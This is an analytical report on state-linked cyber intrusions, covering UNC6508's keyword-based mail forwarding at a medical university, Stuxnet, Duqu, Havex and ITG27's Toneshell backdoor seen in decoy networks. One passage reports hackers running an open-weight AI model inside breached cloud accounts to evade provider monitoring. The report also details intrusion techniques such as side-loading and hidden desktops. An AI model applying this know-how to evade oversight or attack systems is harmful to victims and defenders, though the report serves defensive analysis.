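| Defence strategy | Indo-Pacific command operations, naval assets, military command units, diplomatic and government bodies | Mail with military health institutions |
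| Cyber programmes | Offensive cyber programmes and research | Very little |
| Medicine | Medical research facilities, and the disease chikungunya | A good deal of everyday mail |

This list is much better evidence of what the intruders wanted than a victim's job title or a phishing lure, both of which are ambiguous. If hackers broke into the mailbox of a professor who works on medical AI, for example, they might want her research, but they might also want patient records, her contacts, or a respectable account from which to send more phishing emails. The intruders wrote the list for their own use and tried to keep it hidden, so they had little reason to include anything they didn't want.

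Whitsell and colleagues infer from spelling mistakes in several terms that somebody maintained the list by hand. The list also includes chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease. An outbreak of it began in the Chinese province of Guangdong in July 2025, and The Next Web reports more than 16,000 infections. If that outbreak is why the list includes the term, somebody wrote or revised the list in the second half of 2025, when the group had been inside the university for almost two years.

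Most of the terms concern defence and technology, which is odd for a rule at a medical university. The most likely explanation is that the group was applying a general set of requirements to whatever mail it could reach. It may instead have expected the university's staff to correspond with the armed forces. Whitsell and colleagues say the scope of the list may point to targets beyond the medical victims they identified. If so, the medical victims may be the ones that happened to run a vulnerable application, and the group may have reached defence or AI organisations by other routes.

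Some of the patterns were the work email addresses and phone numbers of members of organisations in the fields that interested the group. An email address would match any message between that person and somebody at the university, on any subject, and a phone number would match messages that included it in the person's signature. The group could therefore have obtained an AI researcher's correspondence with the university even if the researcher worked elsewhere and had a well-protected account.

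The list is weaker evidence of what the group obtained. Many emails that mention "artificial intelligence" have no value to a spy, and a sensitive message that used only a project's code name would not match. Google has not published how many messages were copied, although it was better placed than most investigators to count them because it hosted the receiving account and could see where the intruders had signed in from. The group created the rule no earlier than autumn 2024, so the copying lasted about fourteen months at most.

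The mail rule may not have been the only way data left. Whitsell and colleagues also report that the group searched stored files and email for strategic keywords, but they don't say what it found.

It is also unclear how much AI mattered to the group compared with its other interests. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, based on a later Google report from September 2026, describes a campaign that "specifically targets proprietary AI research". The search terms were much broader, with AI as one subject among several. Google may have had newer evidence by September, but the terms alone don't support the narrower description.

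### The link to China

Whitsell and colleagues attribute the activity to UNC6508 with high confidence, based on shared infrastructure, the repeated use of INFINITERED on REDCap servers, and the choice of targets. That confidence applies to the claim that one group was responsible for these intrusions, but news reports that repeat "high confidence" can easily give the mistaken impression that it applies to the Chinese government's involvement.

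The published case for a link to China is more circumstantial. It rests mainly on two facts: the search terms match China's interests, and the group routes traffic through hacked routers and rented servers, as many China-linked groups now do. Other governments would also like to read about American operations in the Indo-Pacific. The reference to chikungunya narrows the field somewhat, although the disease occurs in many countries. Google may have more evidence that it hasn't published. But since the search terms are part of the reason for suspecting China, citing China's involvement as proof of what they were for would be circular.

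CyberScoop reports that UNC6508 does not currently overlap with any other publicly known group, so there is no obvious way to check Google's conclusion against another company's research. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations.

### AI models on victims' cloud accounts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered UNC6508 again on 8 September 2026. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that hackers whom Google suspects of belonging to UNC6508 had installed an open-weight AI model in victims' cloud environments that they had already breached. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on computers they control.

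The hackers benefited from computing that somebody else paid for and from greater privacy. OpenAI learned a good deal about the people behind SugarGh0st by reading their ChatGPT prompts. SiliconANGLE reports that running a model locally kept the group's prompts away from that kind of commercial monitoring. A downloaded model also has no user account for its developer to close.

The finding is less certain than some coverage implies. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* reports it as something Google observed UNC6508 doing, but Ticong and SiliconANGLE both keep the word "suspected", which means Google has not confirmed the link.

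None of these accounts explains what the hackers used the model for. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, reported in November that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, among other things. That is a plausible use here, because applying a list of nearly 150 patterns to a whole university's mail must produce many irrelevant messages, which a language model could sort through quickly. But nobody has publicly connected the AI model with the mail rule, or said that the two were at the same institution. Some of the activity may have been experimentation, since Gizmodo quotes Google saying that the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools". The group was also looking into vulnerabilities in AI models.

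Defenders can now rely less on AI companies to notice such activity. Ticong writes that detection depends more on the victim's own cloud security controls, and recommends tracing any unusual computing to an approved project and a known user. A sudden rise in the use of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, may therefore indicate a break-in as well as a budgeting problem. This advice is harder to apply at a research institution than at most organisations, because researchers already use a lot of computing and their needs change from month to month.

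An unexplained bill is also poor evidence of who is responsible. SiliconANGLE describes another attacker who used an access token exposed on the code-sharing site GitHub to start powerful machines at a victim's expense in April. Criminals steal AI research too. SiliconANGLE also reports that a group stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both unless the group was paid.

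Resetting a stolen account's password stops neither the AI model nor the mail rule, because the intruder has already set them up. Ticong advises organisations to check for changes made through a compromised account, including new servers, scheduled jobs and forwarding rules. They should also end the intruder's sessions and replace exposed passwords before deleting anything, because an intruder who still has access could set everything up again.

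### Gaps in the investigation

Google found INFINITERED at multiple organisations but hasn't published the number. Patrick Whitsell, one of the Google analysts who wrote up the case, told CyberScoop that the known victims were probably "only a fraction of a larger campaign". He based this on the breadth of the search terms and the group's ability to stay hidden for more than a year, which are good reasons to expect more victims but not enough to estimate how many. He said several unconfirmed cases were still under investigation.

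The known victims may also be unrepresentative. Google can search for organisations where the group used the same malware, but would have more trouble recognising a break-in where the group used something else. It presumably also sees more when a victim uses Google's email service. Whitsell said there was some unconfirmed evidence that UNC6508 is a large group with several sub-teams. If so, the methods used at the medical university may be only one team's.

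Much of the evidence was probably gone by the time investigators arrived. The break-in at the university was more than two years old, and many organisations delete detailed logs long before that, which may be why nobody could confirm how the group got in. The malware could also erase the passwords it had stored, and each entry had an expiry date sixty days ahead. If REDCap deletes expired entries, investigators would have found only the most recent ones. They may never have had a complete list of the people whose passwords the group captured.

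Reports differ on when Google discovered UNC6508. CyberScoop says late 2025, while SecurityWeek says Google had been tracking the group since early 2025. Both could be right if analysts had noticed some of the group's activity before they found the breach at the university. Google first mentioned UNC6508 publicly in February 2026 and published the full case in June.

Google also has a commercial interest in how people understand the case. The Hacker News identifies the mail service the group abused as Google Workspace, and Whitsell and colleagues recommend several Google products. They stress that many cloud office suites have similar rules. This is true, and The Hacker News agrees, but the only documented case involves Google's suite.

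iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* notes that Google did not name the targeted organisations. Victims may be more willing to share evidence if they can stay anonymous, and without their help there would have been much less to publish. But it means that outsiders can't compare Google's account with the victims' own. Google says it notified the affected organisations, but it doesn't say whether anyone told the people elsewhere who had been writing to them. Someone who discussed an unpublished AI project with a colleague at one of these institutions in 2025 may have no way of finding out whether a copy went to the group's Gmail account.

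## Malware analysis and court records on industrial control vendors

Some industrial control vendors are publicly known as victims, unlike the institutions that UNC6508 entered. They became known mostly because analysts found traces of them in malware or American prosecutors described them in an indictment.

Intruders have used these vendors in three ways. They have stolen designs and customers' files. They have hidden malware in a vendor's software so that customers would install it. In the Stuxnet case, they infected contractors who worked for industrial plants, apparently so that the contractors would carry the malware to a site with no internet connection. Customers need different defences against each. A power company can check an installer or an engineer's laptop before using it on a control system, but it can do little about drawings stolen from its supplier.

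### The contractors who received Stuxnet first

Stuxnet is a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Its makers most likely wanted to interfere with the motors that spin Iran's uranium centrifuges. *Stuxnet* (2014), an analysis by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes it as the first known cyber-weapon. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) describes an older candidate, fast16, which is malware from 2005 that slightly falsified the results of software for simulating processes such as detonation.

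Iran's enrichment sites had no direct internet connection, so the makers of Stuxnet needed another way in. A log inside the worm helped analysts work out what the makers tried. Each time the worm infected a computer, it added that computer's name, internet address and Windows domain (the name of the office network) to the log, which every new copy carried. A copy from the fifth computer in a chain therefore listed the four before it, and analysts with enough copies could trace each branch back to its start.

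Symantec, an American security company, analysed more than 3,000 files. It reported in February 2011 that the worm had spread from five organisations, which it did not name. Kaspersky studied more than 2,000 files and tried to match the domain names to real companies.

| Domain in the log | Company, according to Kaspersky | Business | First infections | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIE | Foolad Technic | Automation, mostly for steel and power plants | June 2009, April 2010 | High |
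| BEHPAJOOH | Behpajooh | Industrial automation | June 2009, March and May 2010 | High; the domain is the company's name |
| NEDA | Neda Industrial Group | Automation for power, cement, oil and gas | July 2009 | "Beyond any doubt" |
| CGJ | Control-Gostar Jahed | Design and installation of control systems | July 2009 | "Practically confident" |
| KALA (from computer names) | Kala Electric or Kala Naft | Centrifuges, if Kala Electric | May 2010 | Undecided between the two |

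Four of the five companies supplied control systems. A shorter Kaspersky article places all five in that field, but this describes the fifth only loosely, since it manufactured centrifuges. Kaspersky favors Kala Electric over Kala Naft as the company's identity, partly because Kala Electric would have been an ideal target for a worm meant to damage centrifuges. That is reasonable, but it assumes the worm's purpose, so the identification can't also be evidence of that purpose.

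The log shows who was infected first more clearly than how the attackers reached them. At Foolad Technic, the worm infected its first computer only a few hours after its makers compiled it (turned their code into a finished program). Kaspersky thinks this almost rules out a USB stick, since nobody could have delivered one so quickly. This argument assumes that the date inside the file is genuine and that the clocks on the makers' computer and the infected one were roughly right. At Kala, the worm infected three computers separately on the same day, which makes an email attachment unlikely.

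Only one infection in Kaspersky's account clearly passed from a contractor to a plant. On 24 April 2010, a month after the second attack on Behpajooh, the worm moved from that company's network to one that most likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. From there it spread to thousands of computers within two or three months, and by July it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. Kaspersky believes the attackers had lost control of it.

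The infection at the steelworks shows that an infected contractor could pass the worm on, but nobody has used the log to trace a path into an enrichment plant. Kaspersky thinks the contractors were probably the route and says it is still uncertain which plant was the target. In the copies Kaspersky had, the infections at Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed never spread beyond those companies' own networks.

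The attackers may also have wanted information from the contractors themselves. Stuxnet collected information about STEP 7 projects, the files in which engineers keep the programs and settings for Siemens controllers. Foolad Technic would have held such files for many of Iran's largest industrial plants, and the attackers infected one of its computers twice.

Stuxnet's log doesn't identify who made the malware. The usual attribution to the United States and Israel comes from press disclosures. KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a security journalist's site, mentions them in its report on a different vendor.

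### Stolen designs

In October 2011, CrySyS, a laboratory at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, sent Symantec a piece of malware that shared a lot of code with Stuxnet. The laboratory had named it Duqu. Symantec (2011) found nothing in it that could operate industrial equipment. Duqu was a remote access Trojan, and its operators used it to install a second program that recorded keystrokes and gathered information about the network.

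Symantec concluded that the operators were looking for material, such as design documents, that would help them attack someone else later. Its first summary, *W32.Duqu*, gives industrial control system manufacturers as an example of the targets. The 23 November version refers more vaguely to "industrial infrastructure and system manufacturers" and adds that some targets were outside industry. The later wording is safer because Symantec could not firmly identify the victims. It had confirmed infections at six possible organisations in eight countries, including Iran, India, France and Vietnam, but could trace some of them only to an internet provider.

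In one case Duqu arrived as a Word document attached to an email written for the target. Opening the document triggered a Windows flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and the malware installed itself without further action by the victim. Symantec didn't know whether the other victims had received anything similar. The installer in its sample worked for only eight days, so anyone who opened the document later would have seen nothing unusual.

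The operators took steps to hide Duqu. It started with Windows as a driver, the kind of software that normally runs hardware, and one version carried a valid digital signature. Symantec believes the operators stole the signing key from a company in Taipei. Duqu sent stolen data out of the network attached to image files. It could also pass commands through one infected machine to another that had no internet connection, which is useful in a company that keeps its engineering systems separate from its office network.

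Duqu also deleted itself after 30 days unless the operators extended that period. Earlier victims may therefore have had nothing left to find, so the count of six organisations is probably too low. In one of the known cases, the operators don't seem to have obtained any sensitive data, and Symantec lacked details of some others. There is good evidence that somebody with access to Stuxnet's source code looked for this kind of information, but much less evidence that they obtained it.

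Intruders stole files from Telvent, which made OASyS, a supervisory system for pipelines and parts of the grid. Dale Peterson, a specialist in control system security, wrote that Telvent had dominated the market for oil and gas pipelines for two decades. On 10 September 2012, Telvent's Canadian branch learned of the intrusion, which also affected operations in the United States and Spain. In letters obtained by KrebsOnSecurity, Telvent told its customers that the intruders had installed malware and taken OASyS project files.

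Project files adapt a general product to one customer. Power Magazine reports that Patrick Miller, head of EnergySec, a non-profit that helps energy companies with security, said nearly all project files reveal something about the architecture of the customer's system. Someone who wants to disrupt a particular pipeline might learn more from its project files than from the product's source code.

Telvent also used direct connections to customers' systems for support. It cut them off indefinitely, but said it had no reason to believe that the intruders had learned how to enter a customer's system. Peterson, however, listed an attack through those connections among the possible serious consequences. By 5 October, Telvent's parent company, Schneider Electric, was saying that there was no evidence the attackers had ever been able to reach customers' networks, though it was early to be certain,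 less than a month after Telvent discovered the intrusion.

ProcessOnline's *Chinese hacker group blamed for Telvent customer file hacking* (2012) reports that Telvent blamed a Chinese team called the Comment Group. KrebsOnSecurity, which had Telvent's letters to customers, credits the attribution to Joe Stewart, a malware researcher at Dell SecureWorks. Stewart recognised the names of the malware and of a website listed in the letters. Such a match is a sensible basis for a first opinion, but it depends on no other team having used the same tools.

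The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2017) accuses three men linked to Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, of breaking into Siemens and two other companies. Wu Yingzhuo and Dong Hao founded Boyusec and held shares in it, and Xia Lei worked there. According to the indictment, Dong entered Siemens's network through a backdoor in June 2014, copied a file of scrambled passwords and tried to decode some of them. He also allegedly tried to log in to other computers with employees' stolen credentials. Between June and August 2015, the conspirators allegedly took about 407 gigabytes of data from the company's energy, technology and transport businesses.

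Prosecutors say almost nothing about what was in the 407 gigabytes of files taken from Siemens. They give much more detail about Trimble, an American maker of satellite positioning equipment. Trimble allegedly lost at least 275 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the amount taken from Siemens, but this included a hardware schematic, production costs and the launch timetable for a product still in development. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm* mentions trade secrets only in Trimble's case. The Siemens files may have included designs for its controllers, or may have been mostly ordinary business files.

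The remaining victim was Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm. The conspirators allegedly set up a rule that forwarded a prominent economist's incoming email to an account they controlled. UNC6508 used a similar mail rule that covered a whole organisation.

The indictment describes theft for commercial advantage and private gain, and does not accuse the Chinese government of involvement. The claim of a state link comes from security researchers, who told CyberScoop that the men had taken part in an espionage operation connected to a foreign intelligence agency (*DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*).

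Intruders can also get project files from a vendor's customers. Kaspersky ICS CERT's review describes a 2026 campaign against Rockwell Automation controllers that American infrastructure operators had left exposed to the internet. The attackers copied the project files and falsified the readings on operators' screens, and didn't need to enter Rockwell's network to do either.

### Havex in vendors' installers

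The group that analysts call Dragonfly, or Energetic Bear, used industrial control vendors to reach the vendors' customers. In 2013 and 2014, it replaced installers on several vendors' websites with versions that installed the working product along with Havex, a remote access trojan (RAT) that opened a backdoor on the customer's computer.

Symantec's *Dragonfly* describes three such vendors:

- One sold software for connecting to controllers remotely. It noticed the change soon afterwards, but by then there had been 250 downloads.
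- A European maker of specialised controllers had an infected driver on its site for at least six weeks in June and July 2013.
- Another European company developed systems for managing wind turbines, biogas plants and other energy installations. Its infected software was probably available for about ten days in April 2014.

Daavid (2014) also counted three vendors in *Havex Hunts For ICS/SCADA Systems*, a post for the Finnish security company F-Secure. They were based in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium, and one made industrial cameras, which doesn't fit Symantec's list very well. They are probably the same companies Symantec listed, described differently, though F-Secure suspected there were more.

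The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021), unsealed in March 2022, describes how the group did this at a vendor outside the United States, which it calls Company Two. In August 2012, Marat Tyukov, an officer of Russia's FSB, and others allegedly used SQL injection, sending database commands through the company's website, to obtain the site administrator's username and password. In November they returned and downloaded drivers for the company's products. From 2013 customers could download drivers containing Havex, and an infected version turned up on a supervisory device at an American power plant.

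These accounts describe the group tampering with files on public websites but don't mention it reaching the systems on which vendors wrote their software, so vendors still had clean originals. CISA's *ICS Focused Malware* (2014) advised them to compare the public files with those originals and to sign their software digitally. A digital signature stops matching if anyone alters the file, so a customer can detect the change before installing it.

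Havex first collected lists of files and programs, the victim's Outlook address book and the settings for remote connections to other networks. The operators could then send it further components, one of which searched the local network for OPC servers. OPC is a standard that lets Windows programs exchange data with control equipment, so these servers are a good source of information about what a plant contains. The component recorded each server's vendor and version and requested its tags, the named data points that represent things like a tank's temperature or a valve's position.

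Neither F-Secure nor CISA found any function for changing the equipment's settings. In CISA's tests, however, the search occasionally crashed several common OPC programs, so intruders who wanted only an inventory could have disrupted a plant by accident. Daavid inferred that the attackers had a "direct interest in controlling such environments", but the component itself supports the more modest conclusion that they wanted to know what was there. It is difficult to tell from an inventory whether they were spying or preparing for sabotage.

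F-Secure collected 88 variants of Havex and examined 146 of the servers that controlled them. It traced about 1,500 internet addresses and identified a handful of victims, including two French educational institutions known for technological research, several German and French machine makers, and a Russian construction company. The Russian company is a strange victim because the United States attributes the operation to Russia. Its infection may have been accidental, since an altered installer infects anyone who downloads it.

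The indictment gives a far higher total of more than 17,000 infected devices worldwide. This figure also includes infections through phishing emails and through watering holes, which are legitimate websites that the hackers altered to attack visitors from a particular industry. It therefore does not show how many people installed a vendor's infected software. Prosecutors do not say how many of the devices were control equipment.

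### A job applicant called Kevin North

From 2014 the group shifted its attacks from vendors' downloads to the engineers who work with control systems, a phase analysts call Dragonfly 2.0. This phase relied partly on a commercial construction company in Michigan (Company Three in the indictment), whose server the hackers had entered in early 2014 through a flaw in a security product. They created administrator accounts with names resembling Windows components, and three years later used one of them to create email addresses for four fictitious employees.

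Between late February and the end of May 2017, they allegedly used these addresses to email more than 3,300 accounts at over 500 companies and other organisations, mostly in the energy sector. More than 170 of the organisations were in the United States. Many of the messages looked like job applications. "Kevin North", for example, offered over ten years of experience and listed the Siemens and Rockwell controllers he could program. A recruiter or engineering manager at a power company might well open such a CV. (Other hackers reverse the roles and pose as recruiters.)

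Opening the attached CV made the victim's computer try to fetch a file from the hackers' server. During that attempt, Windows could send the victim's username and a scrambled version of the password, which the hackers could try to decode. Many people at American organisations opened the CV, but at most of them, either the firewall blocked the outgoing connection or staff dealt with the problem before the hackers could use the passwords.

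The emails succeeded at Wolf Creek, a nuclear power plant in Kansas. The hackers allegedly sent ten nearly identical messages to eight employees and were using one employee's account by 11 May. They placed more malware in several users' folders and obtained at least one more account. All of this took place on the business network, which had no direct connection to the control equipment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* also distinguishes between the two.

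The hackers also altered at least six websites that energy engineers were likely to visit. Four belonged to an Illinois company that publishes for engineers in manufacturing, oil and gas, and control systems. Visiting an altered page could give away the same kind of scrambled password that opening the CV could. In April 2017, the network of Westar Energy, a part-owner of Wolf Creek, connected to one of the hackers' servers this way.

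Prosecutors unsealed a separate indictment on the same day against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. It concerns Triton, malware for a Schneider Electric safety system at a refinery outside the United States. Triton was meant to disable the safety system, but a fault made the system shut the refinery down twice in 2017. Prosecutors do not allege that anyone broke into Schneider to build the malware.

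### A developer's build and signing servers

A more recent intrusion nearly defeated the check that CISA recommended after Havex. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Supply chain attack* (2026), published in November, describes an attack on a software developer by a group known as BO Team or Black Owl. In June 2025 the developer noticed that accounts that should not have been accessing its administrators' computers were trying to connect to them, and it called in Kaspersky.

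The attackers entered through a server that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a username and password. By the time investigators arrived, the attackers controlled most of the network, including email, backups and the security systems. They also controlled the servers that build the developer's software and the one that signs it.

With those two servers, an intruder can insert a backdoor before the program is signed. The infected program would have a valid signature, and comparing the public download with the developer's own copy wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because both would contain it. A customer could still notice the program behaving strangely after installing it, but would have little warning before then.

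BO Team normally steals files, encrypts the victim's systems and boasts about it on Telegram. In this attack it set up backdoors and command channels, but destroyed no data and did not boast of a theft. Because the group controlled the build and signing servers, Kaspersky expected the attack to spread to the developer's customers. Investigators partly recovered a log the attackers had deleted, which showed a visit to the documentation for a tool that checks software components for signs of tampering. The attackers may have been studying how the developer would detect them. Kaspersky believes that the developer detected and stopped the attack before they achieved their goal.

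It is doubtful whether this counts as a state-linked attack on an industrial vendor. Kaspersky's industrial security team published the report, but the summary describes the victim only as a software developer and names no government behind BO Team. In its August review, the team calls BO Team pro-Ukrainian and tentatively links it to Head Mare, another pro-Ukrainian group. It counted 20 organisations that BO Team attacked in the first quarter of 2026, and the campaigns it studied targeted Russian organisations in industries such as oil and gas, manufacturing and telecommunications. Many groups take a side in a war without working for a government. The case matters mainly because the same access at a control vendor would be more dangerous than any the Havex operators are known to have had.

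### Putting names to the intruders

Malware analysts can usually establish what a piece of malware can do, and sometimes where it has been, as with Stuxnet, but they have more trouble establishing who used it. For Havex, Symantec looked at when the programmers had compiled their files. They mostly worked Monday to Friday, between nine and six in a time zone four hours ahead of Greenwich, and Symantec placed them in Eastern Europe. Moscow was four hours ahead at the time, but so were Tbilisi and Dubai, and the programmers could have set their clocks wrong.

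Analysts can also disagree about whether two sets of attacks belong to one group. When Symantec linked the 2017 attacks to Dragonfly, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike objected because the source code of some of the malware had leaked in 2010 and any team could have reused it (Fortune, 2017). Meyers still suspected a Russian group because the targets suited Moscow's interests.

The American government later sided with Symantec. In July 2021, CISA updated its old advisory to attribute Havex to Russian state hackers. A month later, a grand jury in Kansas charged Tyukov and two other men, Pavel Akulov and Mikhail Gavrilov, with conspiring in both phases. According to the indictment, all three were in Center 16, a unit of the FSB. CISA and other agencies released a joint advisory, *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), when the indictment was unsealed.

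The indictment has details that no malware sample could provide. It gives the day Tyukov allegedly logged in to three command servers, and reports that the password for their control panels also opened more than 250 other domains used for Havex. Security companies usually lack such evidence, but investigators can get it from the owners of hacked servers and from internet companies, which American courts can order to hand over records.

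The published evidence is less complete on the point that Meyers disputed. Prosecutors describe acts by Tyukov only in the Havex phase, and acts by Akulov and Gavrilov only in the later one. The phases are linked partly because all three allegedly worked in the same unit, and partly because the targets overlap. In July 2012, hackers using the Havex infrastructure read a web page about nuclear power in the United States that mentioned Wolf Creek. In December they stole the passwords of more than 10,000 users, including some who worked at Wolf Creek, from a nuclear consultancy's website. These links make a single operation more plausible than it was in 2017, and prosecutors presumably have unpublished evidence.

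An indictment is an accusation. A grand jury hears the prosecution's case, normally without a defence, and decides only whether there is enough evidence to bring charges. In both announcements, the Justice Department notes that the defendants are presumed innocent. Such allegations are usually tested at trial, but that may never happen in either case because Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens. The State Department has offered a reward of up to $10 million for information leading to an arrest in the Russian case or to the identification of other conspirators.

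Prosecutors also leave things out, because they need to describe only what supports the charges and may prefer to keep intelligence secret. The absence of any reference to the Chinese government in the Boyusec indictment is therefore weak evidence that the men were working for themselves. The indictment of the three Russians, by contrast, gives their military unit, its headquarters address and the ranks of two of the men, so the American government was evidently willing to accuse the Russian military in public.

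## What intruders did inside decoy networks

To record what intruders do minute by minute, which malware samples and indictments seldom show, analysts can invent an organisation and let real malware run on one of its computers. In 2026, IBM X-Force watched the same threat group in two such decoys, one resembling a company specialising in technology for electricity grids and the other a state-level government agency.

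### How a decoy works

The older kind of decoy is a honeypot, a system that defenders deliberately expose to the internet and watch. Forescout, a security company, ran one that looked like a water utility, and a pro-Russian hacktivist group attacked it. Honeypots work well against intruders who scan the internet for weak machines, but less well against ITG27, the group IBM was following, because it emails people it has chosen and has no reason to write to the staff of a company that doesn't exist.

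Analysts get around this by taking malware from a real campaign and opening it themselves on the decoy. The malware contacts its operators as it would from a real victim's machine, and they may then explore the decoy. Proofpoint's *Beyond the breach* describes its analysts doing this in February 2026 with malware from a gang that steals cargo. IBM doesn't explain how its infections began, but presumably its analysts opened the files too.

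Both companies used Deception.Pro, a commercial platform. A customer testimonial on its website says it fools attackers into believing that "an entire enterprise is compromised" and catches activity days after the first infection. Analysts routinely run suspicious files on isolated test machines called sandboxes, but these tend to miss anything the operators do later.

Intruders usually start by examining the network, and a computer with no other users, servers or documents around it is obviously a test machine. *HoneyWin* (2025) describes a decoy Windows computer for company networks. Its designers altered the standard Windows commands that intruders use to explore, so that the output suggests a normal office network, and planted realistic files as bait. IBM also planted fake documents, but doesn't say whether it altered any commands.

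Mühr and Chung's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* describes a worm from 2025 that spreads by USB stick and runs only on computers with internet addresses in Thailand, so a decoy in any other country would have recorded nothing. The worm came from the same group that IBM later watched.

### The hydropower lure

In May 2026, IBM found a hydropower study, supposedly from Nepal's foreign ministry, that named the offices of India's minister of external affairs and minister of power. A link in the document led to a Dropbox archive that contained the malware.

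India and Nepal were discussing energy at the time. Telangana Today's *India discusses energy cooperation with Nepal's new govt* (2026) reports that on 24 April India's ambassador met Nepal's energy minister, who had taken office about a month earlier. A new minister might well send new proposals. The talks continued after the email, and in July the two countries agreed to raise Nepal's capacity to export electricity to India from 1,100 to 1,650 megawatts, according to Chanakya University's *Tripartite electricity cooperation paving the way for subregional energy security*.

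A proposal for joint hydropower would also have looked routine. India accounts for nearly half of the foreign investment in Nepal's hydropower and China for about a third, according to a World Bank report cited in the International Trade Administration's *Nepal Country Commercial Guide*. China's share is contentious, and *India opening power transmission infra sector to Chinese-linked firms* (Tamang, 2026) describes calls in Nepal for diplomacy to remove long-standing barriers to hydropower projects with Chinese involvement. IBM doesn't explain the email's subject line, "China BG", but an Indian official who saw China mentioned alongside a Nepalese power project would have had a professional reason to read on.

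The electricity trade with Nepal seems a closer match for this document than the dispute over the Brahmaputra, which IBM emphasizes more. China is building one of the world's largest hydroelectric stations on that river, upstream of India. The dispute makes hydropower a sensitive subject in Delhi, but the Brahmaputra doesn't flow through Nepal.

IBM found two related archives, one named as a letter to a president and the other containing what looked like a prime minister's talking points. They carried the same malware, so hydropower may have been one of several themes the group was trying.

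### From a project proposal to a backdoor

The hydropower archive used side-loading, as SugarGh0st had. Windows programs keep some of their code in separate files called libraries. The archive contained a legitimate program, renamed "Project Proposal", and a malicious file with the same name as one of the program's libraries. Opening the supposed proposal started the program, which loaded the malicious file and ran the group's code.

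A group best known as Mustang Panda, whose activity overlaps with ITG27's, appears to have used a similar trick elsewhere that spring. *His Holiness The Dalai Lama's 91st Birthday* (2026), a report by the Tibetan computer emergency team TibCERT, describes emails about the birthday and other political events sent to Tibetan activists and human rights organisations. The recipient had to open a program disguised as a PDF. The program then displayed a harmless PDF while loading a malicious library.

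In the Indian campaign, the malicious library was a loader that IBM calls Claimloader. It copied itself and the genuine program into a new folder and set Windows to start that program at every logon. Each time, Claimloader unpacked the backdoor, Toneshell, directly into memory, so Toneshell came back after a restart. Toneshell ran only in memory, so antivirus software had no separate copy to find on the disk.

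Toneshell let the operators run commands on the victim's computer and send files to it. IBM counts this as the tenth version. It communicated over an encrypted web connection, while earlier versions used the group's own protocol. Some copies also contained meaningless text about Harry Potter, presumably to make the code harder to analyse.

The backdoor is a large part of the reason for naming this group. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, wrote in an earlier investigation that nobody had publicly documented any other known group using Toneshell. That could change if somebody shared or stole the code. MITRE ATT&CK's *Mustang Panda*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups, lists IBM's old name for ITG27 as an alias. IBM also treats the two as one group in its headlines, although it says in the text of its 2026 report that their activity overlaps.

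Companies don't agree on the names of the tools either. IBM's work extends an earlier investigation by the security company Acronis, which classified parts of the malware differently. OffSeq's *India's government and energy sectors targeted with ZOHOMURK and MINIRECON* summarises that investigation and says MINIRECON evolved from Toneshell and also uses a web connection. MINIRECON is probably the backdoor that IBM calls Toneshell version 10.

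### Inside the grid technology company

IBM labels its two timelines A and B. Incident A took place in the grid company's network, and incident B in the government agency's.

Nearly all the activity in the grid company happened on the first day. The operators began by querying Windows for the current user and that user's permissions, the running programs, the network's administrators, and the other computers on the network. They also looked up the password rules, including how many wrong guesses would lock an account, and checked the machine's public internet address. They looked up much the same information in the agency, so this is probably a routine.

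About 36 minutes after the malware first ran, the operators started a second backdoor, which IBM had never seen before and named Havencode. It arrived in an archive from the group's own server and also relied on side-loading. Toneshell gave them a command line, but Havencode let them see and use the computer much as someone sitting in front of it would. It had two modes:

- One created a second desktop that the user could not see. The operators could move the mouse, type, and open programs there while the user carried on working.
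- The other showed them the user's own desktop. They could watch but not control it.

The hidden desktop is useful because much of what an intruder wants is easier to reach through a browser or mail program than through typed commands. It also makes the intruder harder to detect, because if the operators open a website from the victim's own computer, the connection comes from a familiar machine and address, and a check for sign-ins from unusual places wouldn't flag it. Havencode could also read the clipboard, where people often copy passwords, and relay other traffic through the infected machine.

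The operators spent about the first five minutes starting and stopping both modes, perhaps because the tool was new to them or didn't work reliably. They then browsed the computer's programs for 83 minutes in all. They had Microsoft Edge open for 52 minutes, Google Chrome for 41 and the mail program Thunderbird for 24, evidently with some open at the same time. They looked into KeePass, a password manager, for only 26 seconds, possibly because it is normally locked with a master password.

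During this time they downloaded a third tool, which opened another copy of Chrome. IBM could not recover the tool, but suggests that it may have extracted the passwords saved in the browser. Shortly afterwards, the operators tried credentials stored in Chrome and passwords that followed the same patterns, but none worked. This is the closest the published account comes to describing credential theft. IBM states in its summary that the operators harvested credentials in both incidents, but gives no example in its detailed description of the agency.

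The operators logged in on Monday and did nothing noteworthy. On Tuesday they logged in again and forced the computer to restart, which ended the incident.

IBM reports no search for industrial equipment or engineering files during incident A, but it doesn't say whether the decoy contained any, so the operators may have had nothing to find. At the Polish heat and power plant, by contrast, the intruder had opened one machine after another with "scada" in its name.

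### Inside the government agency

The operators were quicker to take something from the agency. They only explored on the first day, but on the second they brought in two legitimate programs, WinRAR to compress files and cURL to transfer them. Their first attempt to download cURL failed, so they fetched it from the server that had supplied Havencode in the grid company.

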